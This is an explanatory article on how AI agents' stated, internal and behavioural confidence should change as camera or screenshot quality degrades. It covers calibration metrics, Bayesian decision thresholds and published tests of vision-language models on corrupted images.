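# How AI agents' confidence changes when their perception degrades

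## What does it mean for an agent's confidence to degrade gracefully?

An AI agent is a computer system that takes in information about its surroundings, chooses actions and carries them out without a person directing each step. Many agents rely on images. Self-driving cars and robot arms use cameras, and computer-use agents, which operate software through its screen, mouse and keyboard, use screenshots. When these images are dark, blurred, partly blocked or out of date, an agent that acts on them will make more mistakes. Its confidence degrades gracefully if it falls at the same rate as the agent's accuracy as the images get worse, and if the agent acts more cautiously as a result.

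Suppose a delivery vehicle with a forward camera is approaching a pedestrian crossing at 40 km/h. In clear air, its software labels the crossing "empty" with a confidence of 0.97, and such labels are right about 97 times in 100, so the vehicle carries on. Then fog drifts across the road. The camera still delivers thirty well-formed frames a second, but a person in a grey coat now differs from the background by only a few shades, and the label "empty" is right only 70 times in 100. The vehicle is programmed to slow down whenever its confidence drops below 0.90. This cut-off is a threshold, the confidence below which an agent does something other than proceed. The vehicle will brake if its confidence falls to about 0.70 along with its accuracy, but it will take the crossing at full speed if its confidence stays at 0.96.

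Observation quality fell in this story, though nothing mechanical broke. Observation quality is how much a sensor reading or screenshot reveals about the facts the agent needs. It depends on the question as well as the picture, so the same fog might leave a traffic light perfectly readable. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) uses a similar example, in which a car whose detection network cannot confidently tell whether something is in the way should rely more on its other sensors for braking. That only works if the network's confidence drops when it should. The vehicle could also hand the decision to a remote operator or another system, which is called deferral, or it could pull over. Pulling over is one kind of fallback, the general term for what a system does when it stops performing its task normally.

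### A term from reliability engineering

Engineers were writing about graceful degradation long before anyone studied confidence in neural networks. *A Reliability Model for Gracefully Degrading and Standby-Sparing Systems* (Borgerson and Freitas, 1975) analysed the ways such computers crash, including by running out of resources. *Using Architectural Properties to Model and Measure System-Wide Graceful Degradation* (Shelton and Koopman, 2002) later defined a system as degrading gracefully if the failure of its parts reduces its usefulness gradually. At the other extreme is a brittle system, where the loss of any one part takes down the whole. In the paper's lift example, if the component that picks the next floor stops sending messages, the motor controller falls back on stopping at every floor, which is slow but still gets passengers where they are going.

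The lift keeps working because missing output is easy to detect. Shelton and Koopman assume that a component either delivers its output or delivers nothing, and they explicitly exclude components that send well-formed but invalid data. A camera in fog is one of the excluded cases, because it keeps sending well-formed images and no part of the system registers a fault.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes failures that come with a warning from "unsignaled" ones, and counts a warning without a failure as a false alarm. In an agent that works from images, low confidence serves as the warning, so a wrong label at 0.96 confidence is an unsignaled failure, and a right label at 0.40 is close to a false alarm.

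Graceful degradation means something different for confidence than for performance. Engineers want performance to stay high for as long as possible, but confidence that stays high after accuracy has gone is a fault. An agent can therefore have brittle performance and graceful confidence at once, as when its accuracy collapses in light fog, its confidence collapses at the same moment, and it stops. The failure that worries people is cliff-edge degradation, in which confidence stays high until perception has failed and then falls suddenly or not at all.

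### Stated, internal and behavioural confidence

So far "confidence" has meant one number. Real agents offer at least three things to read, and they need not agree.

Stated confidence, which papers usually call "verbalized confidence", is the probability of being right that a model reports in words or numbers when asked. Anyone can get it from a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text. Internal confidence is a score that researchers compute from the model's output probabilities or from how well repeated samples agree. Behavioural confidence is how sure an agent appears to be, judging by whether it proceeds, slows, checks, asks or stops. A vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements, may not state any confidence, so observers have to use the other two kinds.

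Suppose a computer-use agent copies the total from a blurred invoice into a payment form. When asked how sure it is, it writes "90%", but the probabilities behind its answer are 0.55 for a "3" in the second digit and 0.40 for an "8". It then clicks "Pay" without zooming in, as it would if it were certain. An overseer would draw a different conclusion about the agent's confidence from each of these three signals.

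There is fairly strong evidence that the signals differ, though most of it comes from text questions. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had language models answer a question, rate their confidence, and then choose between showing the answer to a user and replying "I don't know". In seven of the eight combinations of four models and two question sets, confidence on a worded scale predicted whether a model would show its answer clearly better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Token probabilities (the probabilities a model assigns to the pieces of text it outputs) showed this pattern in only two. One interpretation is that stated confidence mostly reflects how ready a model is to commit to its answer.

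*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) seems to contradict this result. It found that models often stated their uncertainty accurately and then failed to act on it, even under severe penalties for error. Both results can hold, because a model may withhold the answers it rates lowest and still withhold far too few of them when errors are heavily penalised. Internal confidence also affects behaviour. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) altered one model's internal activity and found that it declined fewer questions when they boosted its confidence and more when they suppressed it.

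Even a single kind of confidence changes with how the model is asked for it. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), one model facing uncertain scenarios wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words, 27% when it could abstain and 80% when it had to give a number. Researchers also disagree about which signal is better. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) attributes part of this disagreement to measurement, because the signal that performs better can change with the method of comparison even when the answers stay the same.

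Behavioural confidence needs its own measure. For agents that search for information, *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (2025) counts how often an agent answers at each level of evidence quality. It treats answering on poor evidence as overconfidence and holding back on good evidence as overcaution. The same count would work for the delivery vehicle, with levels of fog in place of levels of evidence. A finer method tracks the probability of each possible action as the agent reasons. Using this method, *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found that the median decision was settled about halfway through the written reasoning. Doubts that an agent writes near the end may therefore come after it has made its choice.

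### Noise in the reading and unfamiliar input

An agent can be unsure for two different reasons. One is that its input lacks the information it needs. In thick fog, a camera frame may contain no trace of a pedestrian, and no software could recover the missing information. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. The other is epistemic uncertainty, a lack of knowledge that more training data could in principle reduce. For example, a sharp frame might show something that was missing from the training data, such as a person carrying a mattress over their head. A human would understand the scene at once, but the network may not. Epistemic uncertainty tends to come with distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a system was trained or calibrated on and those it meets in use.

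Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the standard way of splitting the two. In words:

total uncertainty = average uncertainty within each model + disagreement between models

If two separately trained networks each give a 0.5 probability that the foggy frame contains a pedestrian, each prediction has one bit of entropy, the maximum for a yes-or-no question. Their average also has one bit, all of it from noise. If one network gives the mattress a probability of 1.0 and the other gives it 0.0, each prediction has zero entropy, but their average still has one bit, all of it from disagreement between the networks. The averaged confidence is 0.5 in both cases, so an engineer can't use it alone to determine which problem the agent has.

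The distinction between noise and missing knowledge matters in practice because the remedies differ. Waiting for a gap in the fog may help, but ten more frames of the mattress probably will not, so in that case it is better to defer. A deployed language model is normally a single trained version, with no second one to disagree with it. Lin and colleagues point out that treating that version as the only possible one counts all the uncertainty as noise, even when the cause is missing knowledge. They add that the distinction is even less clear for agents, because uncertainty from a noisy or stale observation counts as noise at the moment of reading, yet the agent can sometimes reduce it by looking again. Fog can also cause both kinds of uncertainty, since it removes information and makes the picture unlike the clear-weather images that a network may have trained on.

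### The graded-severity test

To measure how an agent's confidence changes as its view worsens, researchers need to degrade the view by known amounts. The usual method goes back to Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They took photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and used software to apply 15 kinds of corruption, including sensor noise, motion blur, snow, fog and heavy JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. The labels stay the same, so any extra mistakes come from the corruption. They asked researchers not to train on these corruptions, because they wanted to test how networks perform on corruptions they hadn't seen.

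Hendrycks and Dietterich score classifiers on their errors, not their confidence. They describe a classifier as "degrading more gracefully" when its error rate rises less from its own baseline on clean data. A network that goes from 30% errors to 40% degrades more gracefully than one that goes from 10% to 35%, although it makes more errors on both clean and corrupted data. ResNet networks made far fewer errors than the older AlexNet, but on the relative score, which measures the rise in errors, Hendrycks and Dietterich saw signs that robustness itself had declined.

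The same test can assess confidence if researchers also record a confidence with every answer and plot it beside accuracy at each severity. *Know What You do not Know* (Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, 2025) did this with three commercial VLMs, using noise, blur and compression.

In such plots, severity 3 of fog and severity 3 of brightness are not equally harmful, since fog hides objects more often. Severity is also only a proxy for observation quality, because a blur can make a number plate unreadable without making it harder to tell whether it is daytime. Models also sometimes refuse to answer questions about badly damaged images. Borszukovszki and colleagues marked refusals as neither right nor wrong and recorded no confidence for them, which is reasonable, but at high severity the lines therefore cover only the images for which a model gave an answer.

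### What the plot can show

The table gives invented figures for four agents, as accuracy / average confidence in per cent. Severity 0 is the undamaged image.

| Pattern | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both fall together | 95 / 95 | 90 / 91 | 80 / 79 | 65 / 66 | 45 / 47 | 30 / 31 |
| Confidence stays flat | 95 / 95 | 90 / 95 | 80 / 94 | 65 / 94 | 45 / 93 | 30 / 93 |
| Confidence drops late | 95 / 95 | 90 / 95 | 80 / 94 | 65 / 93 | 45 / 92 | 30 / 35 |
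| Confidence falls, accuracy holds | 95 / 95 | 95 / 80 | 94 / 65 | 93 / 50 | 92 / 40 | 91 / 30 |

An ideal observer, which draws exactly the conclusion each reading justifies, would produce the top row. Confidence degrades gracefully in that row, even though the agent performs very poorly at severity 5.

Confidence is flat when it stays the same as perception degrades, as in the fog case from the beginning. Borszukovszki and colleagues give a small real example. They asked GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, what was on a sheep in a photograph. On the clean image, it correctly answered that there was a tag on the ear, with 95% confidence. With noise added at severity 2, it answered that there was nothing unusual, again with 95% confidence.

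The late drop is easier to miss. Someone who tested this agent only on clean and ruined images would find nothing wrong, because confidence and accuracy roughly agree at both ends. They diverge at severities 3 and 4, where the picture still looks usable but the agent is often wrong. Both this row and the flat one show cliff-edge degradation.

In the bottom row, the agent sees well enough but acts as though it can't. A delivery vehicle like this would halt in every patch of haze. This fault is much safer than flat confidence, but it makes the vehicle less useful, and a safety test that counts only accidents would not detect it.

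Many real cases fall between the rows. Borszukovszki and colleagues blurred a photograph of a bridge in Kyoto in steps and asked Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, where it was taken. The model's stated confidence fell, as it should have, from 90% to 60%. But by then it had changed its answer to Lake Como in Italy, so 60% was still far too high.

### Scoring the match between confidence and accuracy

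The lines on a plot show averages. An agent could lower its confidence to 0.70 on every foggy image, be right on 70% of them, and match the top row of the table without indicating which 30% are wrong. Researchers therefore score two properties separately.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and the share of answers that are right. In the example of Guo and colleagues, of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. The usual score is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

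ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here n is the number of answers, nₘ is the number in group m, and accₘ and confₘ are that group's accuracy and average confidence. An ECE of zero means that average confidence equals accuracy in every group. ECE ignores whether confidence is above or below accuracy, so an overconfident agent and an underconfident one can get the same score. The score also depends on how one groups the answers, and Lin and colleagues warn that this choice can change which method scores best.

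Error-detection AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is chance level. The score is undefined when there are no errors.

Ten answers are enough to show how far apart the two can be. Agent A gets nine right and one wrong, and reports a confidence of 0.9 every time. All ten answers land in one group, with accuracy 0.9 and average confidence 0.9:

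ECE = (10 / 10) × |0.9 − 0.9| = 0

That is a perfect score, but the agent's AUROC is only 0.5, because all nine right answers tie with the wrong one. A confidence threshold can't filter out the error without also excluding every right answer. At 0.85 the agent handles all ten cases, and at 0.95 it handles none. In selective prediction terms, its coverage (the share of cases it handles itself) is either 100% or zero, and its selective accuracy (its accuracy on those cases) never rises above 90%.

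Agent B gives the same ten answers, but reports a confidence of 0.7 for each right answer and 0.3 for the wrong one. Its ECE is 0.9 × |1 − 0.7| + 0.1 × |0 − 0.3| = 0.30, which is very poor. Yet its AUROC is 1, and with a threshold of 0.5 it handles the nine cases it gets right and passes the tenth to a person.

B's fault is also easier to repair. Temperature scaling corrects a model's confidence by dividing the raw scores behind its probabilities by a constant, the "temperature", fitted on held-out data. A temperature of 0.25 would move B's 0.7 to about 0.97 and its 0.3 to about 0.03, cutting the ECE to roughly 0.03. Kumaran and colleagues note that the correction leaves AUROC unchanged (strictly, this holds when there are two possible answers). It can't help agent A, because A's ten identical confidence values would still be identical after scaling.

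At least one real model behaves much like Agent A. In *Bigger or Cheaper?*, Ferdous (2026) tested small VLMs on food photographs, both clean and with six kinds of damage. One two-billion-parameter model's stated confidence was better calibrated than its internal confidence, with an ECE of 0.011 against 0.053. But its stated confidence was worse at detecting errors, with an AUROC of 0.56 against 0.95. Ferdous concludes that AUROC is the more informative measure when a confidence signal hardly varies.

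That seems right, but AUROC also has a limitation: when measured within each condition, it can miss changes in confidence between conditions. Suppose an agent gives right answers a confidence of 0.95 and wrong ones 0.60 in clear air, but 0.99 and 0.92 in fog. The AUROC is 1 in both conditions, yet a confidence threshold of 0.90 stops every error in clear air and none in fog.

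## How should confidence and action change as the view gets worse?

An agent's confidence should fall exactly as much as its accuracy, but its willingness to act may have to fall much more. A model with a single yes-or-no fact is enough to show both, and it produces numbers that we can compare with the behavior of real systems.

### One fact and a noisy reading

Suppose a fact x is equally likely to be +1 or −1. For the delivery vehicle, +1 could mean that the crossing is empty and −1 that someone is on it. The agent receives only a reading o, which is x plus Gaussian noise, a random error that follows a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation s. A larger s means a worse view, as in thicker fog.

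If x is +1, the chance of a reading near o is proportional to exp(−(o − 1)²/2s²). If x is −1, it is proportional to exp(−(o + 1)²/2s²). Both values were equally likely beforehand, so by Bayes' rule the odds in favour of +1 are the ratio of these two quantities. The squares differ by 4o, which makes the ratio exp(2o/s²). Written as a probability:

P(x = +1 | o) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2o/s²))

The agent's best guess is the sign of o, and the same formula, applied to the absolute value of o, gives the confidence it should have in that guess. A reading of 0.5 justifies a confidence of 0.98 when s is 0.5, 0.73 when s is 1 and only 0.56 when s is 2. The agent therefore needs to know both the reading and how noisy it is to work out how confident to be.

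A guess is wrong only if the noise moves the reading across zero, a distance of 1, or 1/s standard deviations. Accuracy is therefore Φ(1/s), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. Accuracy is about 0.98, 0.84 and 0.69 for s = 0.5, 1 and 2, and it approaches chance level, 0.5, as s grows.

If an agent knows s, its mean confidence equals its accuracy. For example, take s = 1 and collect every case in which its confidence is 0.73. The readings in these cases are +0.5 and −0.5, and by the formula the guess is right in 73% of them. Confidence matches accuracy in the same way at every other level, so their averages match too. Hangya, Sanders and Kepecs proved this in *A mathematical framework for statistical decision confidence* for any kind of noise and any number of options, provided that confidence is the true probability of being right given the reading.

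That condition is hard to meet, because the agent may not know how hard each case is. Hangya and colleagues also considered an observer who faces cases of every difficulty, mixed together and unlabelled. Under fairly simple assumptions, its mean confidence on cases with no information is exactly 0.75, although it gets only half of them right. Noise makes each of these cases look like one with some real evidence for one side or the other. The observer is still reasoning correctly, and its confidence matches its accuracy over all cases together. If it can learn how hard the current batch is, its confidence on the cases with no information drops to 0.5.

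This matters for the graded-severity test, where researchers sort results by a severity they never told the model. Some overconfidence on the worst images is therefore excusable. I would not excuse much of it, though, because blur and darkness are usually visible in the image.

### An agent that assumes clear air

If the agent keeps assuming s = 0.5 in all weather, it still guesses by the sign of the reading, so its accuracy is the same as before and only its confidence changes.

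| True s | Accuracy | Mean confidence if the agent knows s | Mean confidence if it assumes s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.977 | 0.977 | 0.977 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 0.841 | 0.958 |
| 2 | 0.691 | 0.691 | 0.970 |
| 4 | 0.599 | 0.599 | 0.983 |

Confidence dips slightly at s = 1 and then climbs. At s = 4, the agent is barely more accurate than a coin toss but more confident than it was in clear air.

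If the agent always assumes that s is 0.5, its confidence depends only on how far the reading is from zero, and any reading more than about 0.37 from zero gives confidence above 0.95. Heavy noise spreads the readings out, so few fall within 0.37 of zero: 18% when the true s is 1, 13% when it is 2 and 7% when it is 4. The agent treats a reading of −5 as overwhelming evidence for −1. But in clear air that reading would be eight standard deviations from the nearest possible true value, so an agent that checked would conclude that the air wasn't clear.

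Something similar happens in real image networks. Shekhar and Rahnev (2024), in *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks*, trained three kinds of network to judge which way striped patterns tilted. They raised the patterns' contrast and variability together, keeping accuracy at about 70%. Confidence still rose, averaging above 0.9 in most cases. The networks' internal scores for the answers had spread towards the extremes, where they convert to high confidence. The effect remained after temperature scaling. Because contrast rose along with variability, the view did not simply get worse, but the result does confirm that a wider spread of evidence can raise a network's confidence without making it more accurate.

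People make a related error. In *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference*, participants had an incentive to report their confidence accurately. Their mean confidence changed with the patterns' contrast but not reliably with the patterns' variability, and they overestimated their accuracy when variability was high.

### When to act and when to ask

Confidence becomes useful when it changes what the agent does. Suppose the agent can either act on its guess or ask a person who always knows the answer. Asking costs A, and a wrong action costs E. If the agent's confidence is p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × E, so acting is cheaper only if

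p > 1 − A/E

Under Chow's rule, an agent should act without asking only when the expected penalty for an error is no greater than the penalty for asking. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits the cost-based model behind this rule to a 1970 paper by Chow. If the penalty is 1 for asking and 20 for an error, the agent should act only when its confidence is at least 0.95. If the person it asks is wrong 2% of the time, the expected penalty for asking rises to 1 + 0.02 × 20 = 1.4, and the threshold falls to 0.93.

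An agent that knows s and applies the 0.95 threshold acts on 90% of cases at s = 0.5, 32.5% at s = 1 and less than 1% at s = 2. Between s = 0.5 and s = 1, its mean confidence falls only from 0.98 to 0.84, but the share of cases it acts on falls by almost two-thirds. Its confidence matches its accuracy throughout, and the steep drop in activity occurs because errors are treated as much worse than asking. Someone who saw only the agent's actions might well mistake this drop for a sudden loss of ability. If an error were only two and a half times as bad as asking, the threshold would be 0.60, and the same agent would act on 99%, 90% and 72% of cases at the three values of s.

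A sudden change in an agent's actions is not evidence that its confidence has failed. To tell whether such a failure caused the change, one has to know the agent's confidence and accuracy at each level of degradation, and roughly how harmful its errors are.

The reverse mistake is more dangerous. At s = 2, the agent that assumes clear air acts in 87% of cases, and this steady activity makes it look competent. In every 100 cases, it makes about 25 wrong moves and asks 13 times, for a total penalty of around 507, compared with 100 if it had asked every time.

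Intermediate actions make the change in behavior less abrupt. Suppose the vehicle can also cross slowly, which adds a delay penalty of 0.5 but reduces the penalty for an error from 20 to 4. Comparing expected penalties as before now gives two thresholds. The vehicle should cross at full speed when its confidence is above about 0.97, cross slowly between 0.875 and 0.97, and ask below 0.875.

Chow's rule tolerates some errors in confidence. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule only requires knowing which side of the threshold the true probability falls on. With a threshold of 0.8, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. Errors that cross the threshold can change the decision, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off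 between mistakes and refusals when the estimated probabilities are wrong. A threshold derived from costs therefore does not guarantee good performance once conditions change.

### Adding up evidence over time

A vehicle doesn't judge a crossing from one frame. The standard account of how an agent should combine readings is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model in which the world moves between states partly at random, the agent's actions influence those moves, and the agent gets readings instead of seeing the state directly. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, set out how such an agent keeps a belief, which is a probability for every possible state. After an action a and a reading o, the new belief in state x′ is

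b′(x′) = P(o | x′, a) × Σₓ P(x′ | x, a) b(x) / P(o | a, b)

The sum is the prediction made from the old belief b, allowing for changes in the world. The factor in front of it weights the prediction for each state by how well the new reading fits that state. The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to one.

An agent can use the prediction step to adjust its confidence as its view gets older. Suppose the crossing has a 5% chance each second of changing from empty to occupied or back. A belief of 0.98 that it is empty should then fall to about 0.67 after ten seconds without a new reading, even if the last image was perfectly sharp. A computer-use agent should likewise become less confident in an old screenshot, because the screen may have changed since it was taken.

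Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the correction step with a tiger behind one of two doors. The agent gets a reward of 10 for opening the right door and a penalty of 100 for opening the tiger's door. It can also listen for a penalty of 1, so gathering information is measured on the same scale as acting. If each report is right 85% of the time, the best policy is to listen until one door has two more reports of the tiger than the other, when the agent's belief that the tiger is there reaches 0.97. If reports are right only 65% of the time, the agent should wait for a lead of five. It then listens longer but acts with almost the same confidence, 0.96.

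The agent's calculated belief is only as accurate as its estimate of how reliable its senses are. Suppose it believes its hearing is 85% reliable when it is really 65%. After a lead of two, it will be 97% confident that a door is safe and open it, but it will find the tiger there more than one time in five.

### Many frames with the same fault

Even with an exact estimate of the noise in each frame, an agent can make serious mistakes if it treats the errors in successive frames as unrelated.

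For the earlier noisy reading with s = 2, averaging 16 frames cuts the standard deviation of the noise from 2 to 0.5 if the noise in each frame is independent, and accuracy rises from 0.69 to 0.98. At thirty frames a second, that takes about half a second. But if a smear on the lens causes the error, every frame has the same error, and the frames after the first add no information. An agent that assumes independence will still count all 16 as separate evidence. Its confidence is then 1 / (1 + exp(−8|o|)), the same formula as for the agent that assumed clear air, so its mean confidence is 0.97 while its accuracy is still 0.69.

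Most cases lie in between. If the errors in any two frames have correlation r, the variance of the average over n frames is

s² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

With s = 2 and r = 0.5, accuracy can't rise above 76% however many frames the agent collects. But the agent computes its confidence as if r were zero, so its confidence keeps rising towards 100%.

Whether a perception error repeats from frame to frame depends on its cause. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) consider an automated car waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. A run of errors about an approaching car's position could make the automated car misjudge its speed and turn dangerously. They argue that errors caused by rain or snow can be treated as independent of each other, whereas a problem caused by the way the other car's surface reflects light recurs in every frame.

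Consecutive errors also do more damage than scattered ones. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car that followed another vehicle and sometimes failed to detect it. Raising the detection rate prevented more collisions only until the rate reached about 75%. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect.

Modern driving models often combine frames inside a neural network, without an explicit belief that an engineer could inspect. According to *RCT-AD* (2026), most methods for this focus on how to bring in past frames and do not always consider how reliable each one was. Features from a degraded frame can then stay in memory and influence later perception and planning.

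A fault that affects several facts in one image seems to do less harm. Azran and Keren (2026), in *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pretrained Perception*, estimated the state of a whole scene from a VLM's answers to separate questions, such as whether a shelf is clear. Their method multiplies the probabilities as if errors were independent, and keeps the smallest set of possible scenes whose combined probability reaches a chosen level, here 90%. They simulated a fault, such as bad lighting, that corrupted several answers at once. In the worst case, the most likely scene was the true one only 3.8% of the time, down from 19% without the fault. The set still contained the true scene in 84% to 98% of cases across the whole test, because it grew as the evidence became weaker. The set's claimed probability was never more than 4.4 percentage points too high.

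The simulation favored the method in one respect, because the probability of each separate fact was correct by design. When the evidence comes through a smeared lens, the same fact is counted 16 times, which did not happen in the simulation.

### One threshold to stop and another to resume

Chow's rule treats each decision separately, so an agent that applies it many times a second can keep switching between acting and stopping. Suppose the vehicle's confidence in patchy fog is 0.96, then 0.94, 0.96, 0.93 and 0.96. With a single threshold of 0.95, it would go, stop, go, stop and go again, although the view has hardly changed.

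Control engineers call this chattering. It can be hard on a machine's actuators, as *Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems* (2013) notes, and it makes a vehicle difficult for other drivers to predict. Software agents can chatter too. *Eureka* (2026) describes an AI system that switches between a general mode and a specialised one, and warns that small errors in estimating the benefit can make it oscillate if the same threshold is used for switching in both directions.

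The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means using one threshold to stop and a stricter one to resume. If the vehicle stops below 0.95 and resumes only above 0.98, the same five readings produce one stop and no restart. *Barrier Pairs for Safety Control of Uncertain Output Feedback Systems* (2022) applies this to a controller that keeps a machine within its safe range. The controller takes over when a measure of danger reaches an upper threshold and hands back control only when the measure falls below a lower one.

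The gap between switching points has to be wider than the measurement noise. *N-dimensional Convex Obstacle Avoidance using Hybrid Feedback Control (Extended version)* (2024) separates the places where a robot switches between heading for its target and avoiding an obstacle, so noise smaller than the separation can't flip a stationary robot back and forth. Another option is to add a delay. In *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers* (2023), the normal controller resumes only after the risk has been acceptable for a set number of seconds. This works against noise that varies from frame to frame, but a smear on the lens can make the risk wrongly appear acceptable for the whole delay.

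With hysteresis, the stopped vehicle keeps waiting at a confidence of 0.96, although it could go under Chow's rule. The wait is worthwhile if stopping and starting have drawbacks, which the simple rule leaves out. Hysteresis also makes behavioural confidence harder to read, because a vehicle at 0.96 may be moving or standing still depending on what it did a moment earlier.

### When accuracy itself collapses

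One could object that a gradual decline in confidence is the wrong goal when accuracy drops suddenly. Perception often fails this way. For example, a number plate becomes unreadable as soon as the blur exceeds the width of its strokes.

When accuracy falls suddenly, confidence should fall just as suddenly, because graceful confidence only has to follow accuracy. If a splash of mud raises s from 0.5 to 4 between two frames, a smooth decline in confidence would leave the agent underconfident before the splash and overconfident after it.

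A smooth line on a plot can also hide sudden failures. Each number plate becomes unreadable at its own level of blur, so an average over thousands of plates may change gradually even though each plate becomes unreadable suddenly.

Some evaluations penalise drops in confidence. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) treats a fall in a detector's confidence after an initial gain as a violation of the consistency that safe perception requires. In one case, confidence climbed slowly to about 0.68 and then fell, and the paper classed the situation as potentially unsafe. That is a reasonable judgement of the detector's perception, since a car that loses sight of an object has less time to react, but it does not show that the confidence was wrong. If rain or a passing lorry hid the object, confidence should have dropped, and training the detector to avoid such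 drops would remove the only warning that its view had worsened.

The objection does have force on timing. At 40 km/h the vehicle covers 11 metres a second, so confidence that falls only when perception collapses may be perfectly calibrated and still come too late. The vehicle also needs a forecast of whether it will still be able to see in two seconds, which confidence in the present reading can't provide. A POMDP can include the chance of losing the view in its model of how the world changes. A vehicle that plans with such a model has a reason to slow down at the edge of a fog bank while it can still see the crossing clearly.

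## Do vision-language models state less confidence when images are degraded?

Vision-language models usually do not lower their stated confidence enough when images are degraded. In most published tests, their stated confidence stays near 90% as images get worse, even when their accuracy drops to the level of guessing. Models do better when they have the option to decline a question, although small changes in wording can determine whether they use it.

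### Three commercial models in 2025

Borszukovszki and colleagues made an early measurement in April 2025, using GPT-4V, Google's Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the results are now mostly of historical interest. The test had 36 fairly easy questions about everyday photographs, 29 deliberately tricky ones about scenes in Japan, and 13 counting tasks, such as estimating the size of a flock of birds. Each model saw every photograph undamaged and then with noise, defocus blur or JPEG compression at five severities, which gave 16 versions of each question and more than 3,700 answers in total.

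On the easy questions, accuracy fell a little and confidence barely moved. Average confidence exceeded accuracy for every model at every severity of every corruption, and the gap widened most clearly under noise. On the tricky questions, the gap was larger and widened under all three corruptions. Confidence fell more slowly than accuracy, and most stated values stayed between 80% and 100%.

The counting tasks instead asked the models for a range that they were 95% sure contained the true number. In most conditions, fewer than a quarter of the ranges contained it. The models' best guesses were often close, but their ranges were far too narrow. Damaging the photographs made no clear difference, because the ranges were already so poor on clean ones.

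The models sometimes refused to answer when images were severely degraded, which is sensible if an image is unreadable. They recognised heavy blur more readily than noise, which they occasionally mistook for a pointillist painting. GPT-4V refused to answer about blurred images much more often than the other two models, and it also had the lowest ECE on them. Under noise, all three models refused at similar rates on the easy questions but still differed in calibration, so refusals explain only part of the difference in calibration.

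Some of the benefit comes from how refusals are scored. They count towards neither accuracy nor average confidence, so a model that refuses the images it would have got wrong improves its ECE without lowering any confidence it states. Refusals still help users by warning them, but the models did not refuse reliably. Out of 208 counting queries each, GPT-4V refused nine, Gemini two and Claude none. One of the photographs showed a bamboo grove with the trunks out of sight, so nobody could have counted the trees.

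### A stated confidence that never moved

Token probabilities were not available for the commercial models, so nobody could compare their stated confidence with their internal confidence. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) makes that comparison for two open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect, of about two billion parameters each. Ferdous showed them 100 photographs of food, each with four dish names to choose from. The models saw the clean originals and versions with six kinds of damage that phone cameras often produce: compression, motion blur, low light, glare, tilt and low resolution. Each kind of damage had three severities, making 19 conditions including the originals.

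The stated confidence of one model, Qwen2-VL-2B, averaged between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions. This did little harm in 18 of them, because accuracy stayed at 0.87 or above. In the most severe low light, which cut brightness to 15% and added noise, accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.22, about what guessing would give with four options. Stated confidence fell by only 0.03, and internal confidence, measured as the average probability of the tokens in the answer, fell by 0.06.

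The other model, SmolVLM, gave a usable confidence number in only one of fifteen trial attempts and otherwise replied with just the name of a dish, so Ferdous measured only its internal confidence. In the same darkness, that confidence fell from 0.94 to 0.84, while accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.42.

Qwen2-VL-2B's stated confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, with an error-detection AUROC near 0.5 in many conditions. The AUROC of its internal confidence was between 0.82 and 0.99 in every condition that produced errors, except severe low light. Ferdous concludes that the model has usable information about its own errors, but that its stated confidence does not reflect it.

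The samples behind that conclusion are thin. An accuracy of 0.99 on 100 photographs means one error, so the AUROC depends on where a single wrong answer ranks. Ferdous calls the difference between the two signals statistically robust in four conditions, but accuracy was 0.99 in all four. Conditions with more errors are better evidence. For Qwen2-VL-2B at the highest severity of each kind of damage except tilt, which caused only one error, the results were:

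| Damage | Errors (of about 100) | AUROC, stated | AUROC, internal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | 5 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Motion blur | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Low resolution | 8 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Glare | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Low light | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The first four rows support the conclusion. In the last, where errors were by far the most common, the internal signal had no advantage.

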